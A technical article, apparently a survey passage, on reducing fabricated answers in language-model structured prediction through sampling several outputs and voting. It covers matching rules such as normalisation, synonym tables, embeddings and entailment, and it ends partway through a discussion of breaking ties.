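# Merging Sampled Language Model Answers by Agreement to Reduce Fabrication in Structured Prediction

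## Structured outputs, fabricated answers and the basic vote

Structured prediction is the task of producing an output with a fixed form, such as a label from a list, a link to a database entry, a set of marked passages, a record with named fields, or a graph. In machine learning, the term first meant training a model on worked examples to predict compound objects, such as the parse tree of a sentence, and it excluded single labels. That distinction is less useful for large language models, because the same model will return a label or a forty-field record from much the same prompt. Because the model writes either output as text, it can write something untrue.

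One remedy is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the answer, or the parts of it, on which the replies agree. Researchers call this self-consistency. It requires several model calls instead of one, but no training. It relies on a simple voting argument that is easy to trust too much.

A construction accident illustrates two of the forms, the label and the span. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) annotates 530 American workplace-safety reports. In one, loose tools struck a worker riding in the cargo area of a van. The label is the accident type, "struck-by", one of four the scheme allows. The spans are stretches of text copied from the report as evidence of the cause: "van was not equipped with rear seats and safety belts" and "unsecured work tools".

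Entity linking matches a name in a text (a mention) to the right entry in a database. In an example from *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), a clinical note mentions type 2 diabetes with neuropathy. The right entry in SNOMED, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, is 44054006, type 2 diabetes. A model without access to the catalogue returned 73211009, the parent entry for diabetes in general.

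*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) uses an invoice record as its demonstration. A line of text reports a payment of 1,530.00 US dollars to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024, and the model has to fill in the vendor, date, total and currency. It gets the vendor and currency right, but gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February.

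### Three faults under one name

A program can reject the bad date on that invoice by checking it against the calendar, without reading the invoice. The other bad field, 1530.50, is a valid number, so detecting the error requires the source text.

An output is invalid when it breaks the required format or names something outside the allowed labels or database. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) gives an example from relation extraction, the task of deciding how two things named in a text are related. The correct label was "Located_In", but the model answered "Org:OrgLocation", a label that does not exist. An output is unsupported when it is well formed but the input does not support it. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that lists someone's occupation as "American country music artist", which passes every format check,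 when the source supports only "country music artist". A wrong choice is an allowed but incorrect answer. Asked how Mozart and Salzburg are related, a model in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) picked "notable_work" from the list instead of "place_of_birth". The text does not support a wrong choice either, but the model selected it from a closed list rather than inventing it.

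Papers call all of these hallucination. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction* classifies the Mozart error as "semantic hallucination", while *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* applies the word to labels outside the list. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (Rathore, Ray and Kumar, 2025) uses it for details of a laboratory procedure that are absent from the source sentence. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of unrelated pairs to which the model assigns some relation, and reports 96.9% for one mid-sized model on one dataset. By that measure, a model that outputs only allowed labels can still hallucinate nearly all the time. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reserves the word for content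 that is fluent and syntactically correct but false or unsupported, which excludes invalid output.

According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the field has no consensus definition of hallucination, and the share of papers that define the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) questions what could have been measured when someone claims that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Because the term is unclear, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) write "error detection" instead in *Too Consistent to Detect*.

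The distinction matters in practice because the faults occur at very different rates. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on extracting records from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The model they ranked first, GPT-5.4, returned a valid record about 99% of the time, filled about 80% of fields with exactly the right value, and got every field right in 47% of records. Their scoring is strict ("United States" earns nothing where the key has "American"), they switched reasoning off where they could, and their company has a model in the ranking, but the gap between valid and correct is too wide for these details to explain. Validity also remains a problem in some cases. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that none of the frontier models it tested early in 2026 produced a valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. In another of its domains, 90% of outputs were valid but only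 12.5% passed.

Voting can remove only errors that change from one sample to the next. An invented occupation or a stray "notable_work" that appears in one reply out of five loses the vote, but an error of any kind survives if the model misreads the text the same way each time. Voting is therefore suited to unsupported values and wrong choices that appear sporadically. Invalid output may lose the vote too, but a rule can remove it with less computation. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, discard candidates with syntax errors before merging. In the clinical-note study, a system that constrained the output format and looked up candidate codes made 3 format violations on 20 notes, against 40 for a plain model, but it still assigned 12 wrong codes.

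### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give the same answer, barring small numerical variations. Voting needs answers that can differ, so it uses sampling, in which the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

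A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of token $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so papers write greedy decoding as $T = 0$.

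Low temperatures produce samples that hardly differ, and high ones produce more bad samples. Most published work uses temperatures in between. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical for self-consistency, and the original experiments used 0.5 or 0.7.

### The original method

Those experiments come from Google. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their procedure samples $m$ outputs from the same prompt, each consisting of some reasoning $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$. A simple parser extracts the answer, for instance whatever follows the words "The answer is". The reasoning then goes in the bin, and the method returns the answer with the most votes:

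$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the formula requires only a plurality. If five samples classified the van accident as "struck-by" twice and as each of the three other types once, "struck-by" would win with a vote share of 0.4.

The vote discards the reasoning because many different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to input $x$ is the sum over all of them, $P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$. Nobody can compute that sum directly, but the vote share estimates it, as Chen and colleagues explain, and the plurality answer estimates the model's most probable answer. Greedy decoding can miss that answer because it follows a single chain, taking the most likely token at each step. In one of the original examples, a 60-mile bicycle trip includes a stop after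 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The greedy chain left out the last 15 miles and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two sampled chains did the arithmetic in different orders and both reached 25.

With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy rose less on commonsense questions, from 75.3% to 81.6% on one set and from 79.0% to 80.7% on another. In the tests closest to structured prediction, the model had to label the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. On one of these, e-SNLI, PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly, 81.0% when it reasoned first, and 88.4% when a vote was taken over several reasoned answers. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the output did not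 improve on a plain count, and most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples.

A single sampled answer can be worse than the greedy one, so part of the gain from voting only makes up for that loss. On a set of algebra questions, a smaller model, UL2-20B, scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 24.9% with a vote over five samples. The fair baseline for a vote is the greedy answer, because comparing it with one random sample overstates the benefit of voting.

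The models of 2022 also had much to gain from voting because they were weaker. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured eight open models on 500 competition mathematics problems. Going from one sample to eight added about one percentage point for models that reason before answering, which started near 95%, and three and a half for those that do not, which started between 84% and 90%. Both groups gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available to them. Voting still helps, but when a model is already right most of the time, taking eight times as many samples improves accuracy very little. Structured extraction, with 80% of fields correct, leaves more room for improvement, though how much voting can improve it depends on how the errors are distributed.

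### Merging answers and scoring them

Wang and colleagues also found that the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of the samples agreed with it, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. That observation led to a second line of work, which uses agreement to detect hallucination. It is easy to confuse with voting because both use the same samples and often the same name. Alansari and Luqman, for example, list self-consistency both as a way to detect hallucination and as a way to reduce it.

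Merging replaces the answer a single call would have given with the plurality answer. Scoring keeps the original output and attaches a number to it, so that a person or program can decide whether to trust it. Tan and colleagues study detectors that score the greedy answer, using extra samples only to check whether the model repeats itself. A score can also be computed without repeated answers. Goh and Mueller, whose company sells a tool that does this, send the finished record back to a language model in five differently worded checks and average the verdicts for each field. On the invoice, their tool scored the date 0.03 and the total 0.16, and left both unchanged.

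Merging can raise accuracy even when the vote shares are a poor guide to which answers are wrong, and vote shares that detect errors well may not help correct them. Vote shares from five samples are also imprecise. If the true probability of an answer is 0.7, its vote share has a standard error of about 0.2, which is tolerable for picking the most common answer but poor for setting a threshold.

### Five votes between two answers

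The case for expecting the leader to be right is much older than language models. The Condorcet jury theorem, from eighteenth-century France, concerns a group of people who vote independently between two options, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. For five voters, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If a model is right 70% of the time on each sample, the chance that exactly three of five samples are right is 0.309, that exactly four are right is 0.360, and that all five are right is 0.168. These sum to 0.837, so the vote raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same three terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%. Taking more samples makes both changes larger.

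| Samples | Vote correct if each sample is right 70% of the time | Vote correct if each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

*Odds Law* (2026) puts the turning point where each sampled answer has exactly a one-half chance of being correct. Above one half the vote converges on the truth, below it the vote converges on the falsehood, and at one half the votes carry no information.

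With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong labels, at 10% each. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, is then right about 43% of the time. If all the errors fall on one wrong label instead, the vote is right 16% of the time. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors are more scattered in the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* makes the same point about scattered errors, but it also says that the method improves steadily with more samples, which is true only for inputs where the correct answer is already the model's most likely one.

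Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe plurality voting as a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the model's most probable answer. They prove that the chance of returning any other answer shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, whether the mode is right or wrong. They took nine samples for each of the same 500 competition problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, the vote went to a wrong answer 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it did so 27.2% of the time. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. In the other failures it never appeared, so no voting rule could have selected it. A tight limit on answer length probably inflated these figures somewhat.

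### What the arithmetic assumes

The 84% figure depends on conditions that real systems only partly meet. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that the jury theorem requires voters to be equally competent, be right more often than wrong, act independently, and each pick exactly one of two alternatives. For a language model, the conditions most likely to cause problems are independence, equal accuracy on every input, and answers that a program can compare.

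Repeated calls with the same prompt and fresh random numbers are independent draws as long as the input stays fixed. But they share the model's weights and therefore its systematic errors, so across a whole dataset the samples tend to be right or wrong on the same items. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured this for three language-model calls that predicted market movements. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent calls of the same accuracy. By the paper's estimate, the three calls were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Varying the input helps a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to build three classifiers of speakers at council meetings, each with different examples or context. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. Under independence, their majority would reach about 94%. It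 reached 87.7%, one point above the best of the three.

Voting can reduce accuracy when a model does better on some inputs than others, even if every sample is independent. If a model is right 70% of the time on each input, a vote over five samples is right 84% of the time. But a model can also average 70% by always being right on half the inputs and being right 40% of the time on the other half. Voting then leaves the easy half at 100% and lowers the hard half to 32%, for a total of 66%, which is worse than a single sample. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will help. That depends on how many inputs have the correct answer as the model's most likely one, which can only be measured with labelled examples.

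The last condition, comparability, is the hardest for structured outputs to meet. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems with a fixed set of answers, and said that open text would need some measure of whether two answers agree. Labels and database numbers already meet the condition. But an invoice total may come back as "1530", "1,530.00" or "USD 1530", and a program that compares strings will count these as three different answers with one vote each.

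## Deciding when two different strings are the same answer

Before a program can count votes, it needs a rule for when two strings (sequences of characters) are the same answer. If the rule is too strict, it splits the votes for one answer among its different wordings, and a less popular answer can win. If it is too loose, it merges different answers and gives the group a larger share of the vote than any of them had separately. Rules range from comparing characters to asking a language model whether two answers mean the same thing.

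### Exact match and normalisation

Exact match compares two strings character by character. It takes almost no compute and is usually enough for labels from a closed list. For other kinds of answers, a difference of one capital letter, trailing space or comma can split the votes for the same answer.

Normalisation rewrites each answer in a standard format before comparing it with the others. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) describes a system that compares a model's answer with answers from a second prompt or a second model, and gives a normalisation rule for each type of field. For categories, the system ignores case and surrounding spaces. For short text, it also drops punctuation and articles. For numbers, it removes currency symbols, units and thousands separators, then accepts a difference of up to one part in a million. For records, it sorts the field names and normalises the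 values. Under the number rule, "1530", "1,530.00" and "USD 1530" become one answer with three votes, and the wrong invoice total of 1530.50 stays separate.

These rules still take very little compute, but they may delete information that matters. Removing the currency makes 1,530 dollars equal to 1,530 euros, which is harmless on the invoice only because currency has its own field. Removing the unit makes 5 milligrams equal to 5 grams. Converting units is safer. *Extracting Polymer Nanocomposite Samples from Full-Length Documents* (Khalighinejad, Circi and colleagues, 2024) converts a filler content of "0.5vol.%" to 0.005 to match its reference data. Deleting only the percent sign would have made the value a hundred times too large. For mathematical answers, cleaning up the text is not enough. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of $1/\sqrt{3}$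 and $\sqrt{3}/3$, which are the same number, and describes the usual solution as a symbolic checker, software that tests whether two expressions are equal.

Dates are hard to compare because models give them at different levels of precision. Chejarla's rule lets a missing month or day match anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, even though those two dates do not match each other. The rule can also hide an error, because if one sample gives only the year and another gives 1 January of that year, the program records agreement, although the source may support only the year. Chejarla specified the date and record rules but did not evaluate them, because none of the test questions had answers of those types.

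### Identifiers instead of names

A system can avoid most of these problems by asking the model for an option number or a database identifier instead of a name. Exact match then works, but someone has to supply a list of the options or identifiers beforehand, and the prompt has to contain it.

An option's label identifies an answer only within a particular list. If the samples see the options in different orders, "B" can stand for different answers, so the program has to translate each letter back before counting. Chejarla did this for a prompt that listed multiple-choice options in reverse, and checked the translation on every question.

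Database identifiers keep their meaning across prompts, but a model that writes them from memory can return a real code for the wrong thing, as the clinical-note model did when it returned the code for diabetes in general. A reader couldn't detect this error from the digits alone. Duplicate database entries also bring back vote splitting, because two samples can choose different codes for the same thing.

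### Synonym tables and the split vote

A synonym table can convert names the model has already written to one standard name each. Khalighinejad and colleagues used such a table to score records that GPT-4 Turbo and several smaller models extracted from 193 papers about polymer nanocomposites, which are plastics or rubbers with very fine particles mixed in. They needed it because the papers call the same filler "silica" or "silicon dioxide". The table came from *ChemProps*, a naming database that Hu, Lin and Brinson (2021) built because aliases that chemists read easily interfere with indexing. The table covered 89 polymers and 159 fillers. Khalighinejad and colleagues applied it when comparing extracted records with the reference data, but the same conversion can come before a vote.

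Suppose ten samples name a filler as follows.

| String | Votes under exact match | Standard name | Votes after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| alumina | 4 | alumina | 4 |
| silica | 3 | silica | 6 |
| silicon dioxide | 2 | silica | (counted above) |
| SiO2 | 1 | silica | (counted above) |

Under exact match, alumina wins with a vote share of 0.4, but only because silica has more names in common use and its votes are split among them. With the table, which counts those names as the same answer, silica wins by six votes to four.

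If these vote shares match the model's real probabilities, more samples would not help, because "alumina" is its most probable string. Small gaps in the table also matter, since without an entry for "silicon dioxide" the two fillers tie at four votes each.

Lookup is fast, and most of the effort goes into building and maintaining the table. In some fields, a public service removes much of that effort. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* describes one that accepts a chemical name or a structural code and returns a list of matching substances with their registry numbers. Its full records include synonyms. A program still needs a rule for names that match more than one substance.

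Tables also fail on names they don't include. Khalighinejad and colleagues found that some predicted names were right in substance but hard to convert to the standard form. Their program matched each name to the closest one in the lists. This corrects spelling mistakes, but without a cut-off, a closest-match lookup will give an unlisted material the name of a listed one and so merge two different answers.

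Many test sets list acceptable aliases for each correct answer. These lists should not be used to merge votes, because the system would then have information during testing that it lacks in actual use. For this reason, Chejarla used them only for grading.

### One name for two things

False merging can happen even under exact match, because different things can have the same name. Georgia is the name of both a country and a US state. Suppose a model has to identify the place a document refers to, and ten samples each return a name and a standard geographical code. Four samples give Armenia (AM), three give the country Georgia (GE) and three give the state (US-GA).

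If the program compares names, Georgia beats Armenia by six votes to four. But Georgia's votes are split between two codes with three each, so Armenia wins with four if the program compares codes. If Armenia is correct, matching on names turns a right answer into a wrong one. The program must also still choose between the two database entries for Georgia, which are tied. Matching on names can also make the vote share misleading, because ten answers of "Georgia" look unanimous even if five mean the country and five mean the state.

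The remedy is to count identifiers, or to count each name together with a field that distinguishes the things sharing it, such as the type of place. A synonym table makes this fault more likely if it lists an ambiguous abbreviation under only one of its meanings.

### Word overlap between spans

Spans rarely have synonyms, but samples often start or end them at different words. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two spans share divided by the number of different words in both together:

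$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the van accident, one sample might copy "van was not equipped with rear seats and safety belts" and another "not equipped with rear seats and safety belts". The first has ten different words, including all eight in the second, so the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. A program that accepts anything above 0.6 would count these as the same evidence.

The calculation takes very little computation, but it ignores meaning. "Van was equipped with rear seats and safety belts" shares nine of ten words with the original and scores 0.9, higher than the genuine match, although it means the opposite. The paraphrase "no seat or belt in cargo area" scores zero, since even "seat" and "seats" are different words. Both problems are less serious when the program first checks that each span occurs word for word in the document. It can then compare positions instead of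 words, which also distinguishes two occurrences of the same phrase.

Jaccard similarity can compare any two sets. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each sampled response into separate claims and computes the Jaccard similarity between the sets of claims. This still requires a way to decide when two claims are equal.

### Embedding similarity

An encoder is a trained model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two answers count as the same if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

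Comparing embeddings can match "seat" with "seats" and many paraphrases without a table, and it takes fairly little compute. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for scoring answers to questions about images, compares the compute needed with that of asking a model about every pair. Embedding needs one encoder run per answer, followed by simple arithmetic. With ten different answers, that is 10 runs, against 90 for a model that examines all 45 pairs in both directions.

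Texts with similar embeddings may not be equivalent. Alumina and silica are both oxide fillers, and the two words occur in similar sentences, so an encoder may place them close together. It can also place opposites close together. No single similarity threshold removes these errors, because two different names can be more similar than two paraphrases.

### Mutual entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning if they entail each other. The test has to run in both directions because a specific answer entails a vaguer one, but not the reverse. For example, "the patient has type 2 diabetes" entails "the patient has diabetes", so a one-way test could merge the two SNOMED entries that the clinical-note study counted as different.

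The best-known use of this test is semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The procedure samples several answers, groups those that entail each other, and computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, if group $i$ has vote share $p_i$, the entropy is

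$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Exact match splits the ten filler answers into four groups, with an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the three names for silica together leaves two groups and lowers the entropy to 0.67. The model looks much less certain under exact match only because silica has several names. Semantic entropy is only a score, but voting over the same groups gives an answer, taken from the largest group. If every sample makes the same mistake, the entropy is still zero.

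Either a language model or a smaller classifier can judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The smaller classifier, called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is trained to make the same three-way decision.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared such groupings with human judgement, using 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with that person about whether the two had the same meaning. The embedding method grouped answers within a set distance of one another, measured as one minus cosine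 similarity.

| Method | Agreement where the answers had several meanings | Agreement where all the answers meant the same |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment judged by an NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, distance up to 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The NLI model did at least as well as the larger and more expensive language model. Embeddings came close with a well-chosen distance threshold and were slightly ahead on one of the three measures, but tripling the threshold reduced agreement from 0.82 to 0.66 on the questions with several meanings. Every disagreement in the last column is a wrong split, so the NLI model separated 11% of pairs that belonged together and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%.

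Entailment models also merge answers that mean different things. Chejarla used a small NLI model to compare short answers to trivia and search questions, then labelled a random 200 of the 9,812 pairs it merged. Of these, 175 were acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different proper nouns, including "kiwano" with "kiwi" and "bagpuss" with "casper". Only one person labelled the pairs. Chejarla expects a larger model would avoid most of these mistakes, but a larger one was too slow for the 297,463 pairs in the experiment. The result is discouraging for extraction and entity linking, where many answers are short names with no sentence around them.

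Merging identical strings first reduces the number of entailment calls. The ten filler answers contain only four different strings, so a full comparison takes 12 calls instead of 90. For larger collections, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses embeddings to find the claims most similar to each claim and tests entailment only on those. A single call to a language model could also judge all the samples together, but then the model does the merging itself.

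### When A matches B and B matches C

Voting assumes that answers fall into separate groups. This requires transitivity, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Unlike exact match, a similarity threshold does not guarantee this.

Take three spans from the van report:

- A: "not equipped with rear seats"
- B: "not equipped with rear seats and safety belts"
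- C: "rear seats and safety belts"

A and B share five of eight words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.625, and so do B and C. A and C share only two of eight words, "rear" and "seats", a similarity of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

The result of the vote can then depend on the order of comparison. A common procedure compares each sample in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if nothing matches. Suppose that nine samples contain A twice, B once, C twice and the unrelated span "unsecured work tools" four times. If B comes first, both copies of A and both copies of C join it, and the answer about missing seats and belts wins by five votes to four. If A comes first, B joins A but C starts its own group, so the groups have three, two and four votes, and "unsecured work tools" wins.

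Numbers matched within a tolerance and Chejarla's partial dates have the same problem. True mutual entailment is transitive, but an entailment model's judgements may not be, because the model makes mistakes.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) and Chejarla both group answers by comparing each one with a single representative of each group. Chejarla notes that the groups can depend on the order of the answers and therefore always uses the order in which the samples were drawn, which makes the result repeatable but no less arbitrary. *HEDGE* joins all answers that a chain of matches connects. This removes the dependence on order, but it can group answers that do not match each other, and one vague answer can connect two incompatible ones. *HEDGE* therefore uses a separate filter for contradictions to keep opposites apart. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* a claim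 can join a group by matching any one member, and a second step breaks up the large groups that result. Tan and colleagues used a stricter test because they wanted to identify errors that a model always repeats. They counted an error only if the greedy answer and 15 samples were all equivalent when compared pair by pair.

Requiring every pair in a group to match is reasonable for a vote, at least when false merges are a serious problem. In the example, B could still fit in either of two groups, so the program needs a fixed rule for such cases. Running the count in several random orders will show how many inputs are affected.

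### Canonical forms and Structured Self-Consistency

A canonical form avoids the problem because the program reduces each answer to it without looking at the other answers. Two answers match if their canonical forms are identical, and identity is always transitive. Standard chemical names and normalised numbers are canonical forms. However, the boundaries between answers are sometimes arbitrary. If a program rounds amounts to whole dollars, 1530.49 and 1530.51 become different answers, while 1530.51 and 1531.49 become the same one.

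Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, apply the idea to whole structured outputs. They test it in VirtualHome, a simulated house where a program carries out chores. The language model has to turn an instruction such as "wash clothes" into goals, a sequence of actions or a set of intermediate states, or describe an action's conditions and effects. Every output must follow a strict format.

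Their canonicalisation function, $\Phi$, takes one sampled output $y$ and does two things. If the output is malformed or uses an action outside the allowed library, the function returns the symbol $\bot$, which marks it as rejected. Otherwise it returns a signature that is the same for all equivalent outputs. Where order does not matter, for example, $\Phi(\{a,b\}) = \Phi(\{b,a\})$. The vote then counts signatures and ignores rejected outputs:

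$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \neq \bot} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Phi(y_i) = z]$$

Finally, the program returns the first sample that has the winning signature. Suppose one sample gives the goal for the washing machine as "plugged in, on", another as "on, plugged in", and a third as "plugged in, off", while a fourth is missing a bracket. The function rejects the fourth and gives the first two the same signature, so they win by two votes to one, whereas exact match would have produced a four-way tie.

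Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the task. Goals are a set, so their order is irrelevant, but the entries in an action sequence are, according to the prompt, executed in the order they are listed. A general-purpose rule that sorts field names, like Chejarla's rule for records, would treat finding the sink and then putting back a cup as the same plan as the reverse. The main drawbacks are that someone who understands the format has to write the function that decides equivalence, and that the method needs extra samples.

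Xu and colleagues tested two small open models on 338 inputs per task, comparing greedy decoding against five samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7. The goal and transition tasks use F1, which combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model returned). All figures are percentages.

| Task and measure | OpenPangu-7B, greedy | OpenPangu-7B, merged | Qwen2.5-7B, greedy | Qwen2.5-7B, merged |
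|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting goals, F1 | 21.4 | 34.3 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Sequencing actions, task success | 14.4 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Setting subgoals, task success | 40.6 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Modelling transitions, F1 | 6.2 | 42.1 | 16.2 | 44.3 |

Every score in the table rises, but the reason is unclear. Xu and colleagues also wrote task-specific prompts with extra rules. In their detailed analyses, they credit several gains to the prompts and the voting together, although elsewhere they say that the method leaves prompts unchanged. They report no run that rejects malformed outputs without also merging equivalent ones. The introduction gives maximum gains of 7.3% in task success and 12.1% in execution success, far below the gains in the paper's results.

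The breakdown of errors suggests that much of the improvement came from discarding samples that a program could not parse, which requires no test of equivalence. For OpenPangu on action sequences, unparseable outputs fell from 8.9% to 0.7%, and errors that the paper classes as hallucination fell from 12.5% to 5.9%, but plans with missing steps rose from 51.8% to 58.5%.

F1 can also rise even when a model fabricates more. When Qwen interpreted goals, recall rose from 16.1% to 51.3% but precision fell from 49.2% to 17.9%. The share of returned goals that were wrong grew from about half to more than four in five, which is a worse result for a user who wants fewer invented items.

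### How much the rule changes accuracy

We have little direct evidence on how the choice of matching rule affects the accuracy of a vote. McCabe and colleagues measured agreement with human groupings, then used one grouping method throughout their main experiments. The VirtualHome results reflect the combined effect of the matching rule and other changes.

The closest evidence comes from Chejarla, who compared normalised exact match with a looser rule, mutual entailment, on two sets of 1,000 short-answer questions, using eight models. The experiment measured error detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Entailment lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement. With five samples, semantic entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.808. This drop may be specific to the small NLI model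 used, which sometimes merged different names. A rule could also hurt detection while leaving most winners unchanged. Across all six of Chejarla's tasks, voting under the normalised rules raised accuracy over the greedy answer by only 0.5 points with five samples and 1.1 points with ten.

Cherif's results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. On 600 answers from four small models, agreement between sets of claims detected errors with an AUROC of 0.638, while semantic entropy tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones. The two detectors differ in more than their matching rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of matching.

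The effect of changing the matching rule on a particular task is easy to measure, because a program can recount stored samples under the new rule without calling the model again. Accuracy can change only on inputs where the winning answer changes, so a person needs to check only those. Chejarla recommends storing the version of the rule with each decision, since answers that matched under one version may not match under a later one.

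## Voting on one label: classification and entity linking

When the model picks one item from a numbered list, exact match is enough to compare the samples. The harder decisions concern the list itself, bad answers, ties, and cases where nothing on the list is right. The same procedure works for accident types, billing codes and database entries:

1. Number the options and give each a name and, where possible, a short description. Add "none of these" if the right answer could be missing.
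2. Draw several answers to the same prompt.
3. Discard answers that do not match an option.
4. Count the rest and return the option with the most votes, settling ties by a rule chosen beforehand.

### Numbered options and invalid answers

A model is much less likely to invent a label when it chooses from a list. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) had 33 models choose primary-care codes from a list of search results, and most of them almost never invented a code, even without voting. Someone who introduces a list and a vote together could easily credit the vote with an improvement that came from the list.

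Constrained decoding can also make invalid answers impossible. Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues (2025), in *AGNUS LLM*, used it to build an entity-linking system that blocks every token that could not continue the name of a candidate. When they removed the restriction from a small Llama 3 model and had a program match each invalid reply to the most similar candidate, F1 on a set of news articles fell from 67.0% to 61.8%, averaged over four ways of describing the candidates. When they required exact matches, scores were close to zero. Constrained decoding needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which not every commercial service offers.

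Where that control is missing, the program has to discard invalid answers before it counts votes, but it should still include them in the total when it calculates the vote share. If three of ten samples choose the same option and the other seven are unusable, the share is 0.3. Leaving out the seven would make the answer look unanimous.

### Breaking ties

An odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are two options. Suppose a model gives three labels with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three samples tie 18% of the time, when all three labels differ. Five samples tie 28% of the time, when two labels get two votes each and the third gets one.

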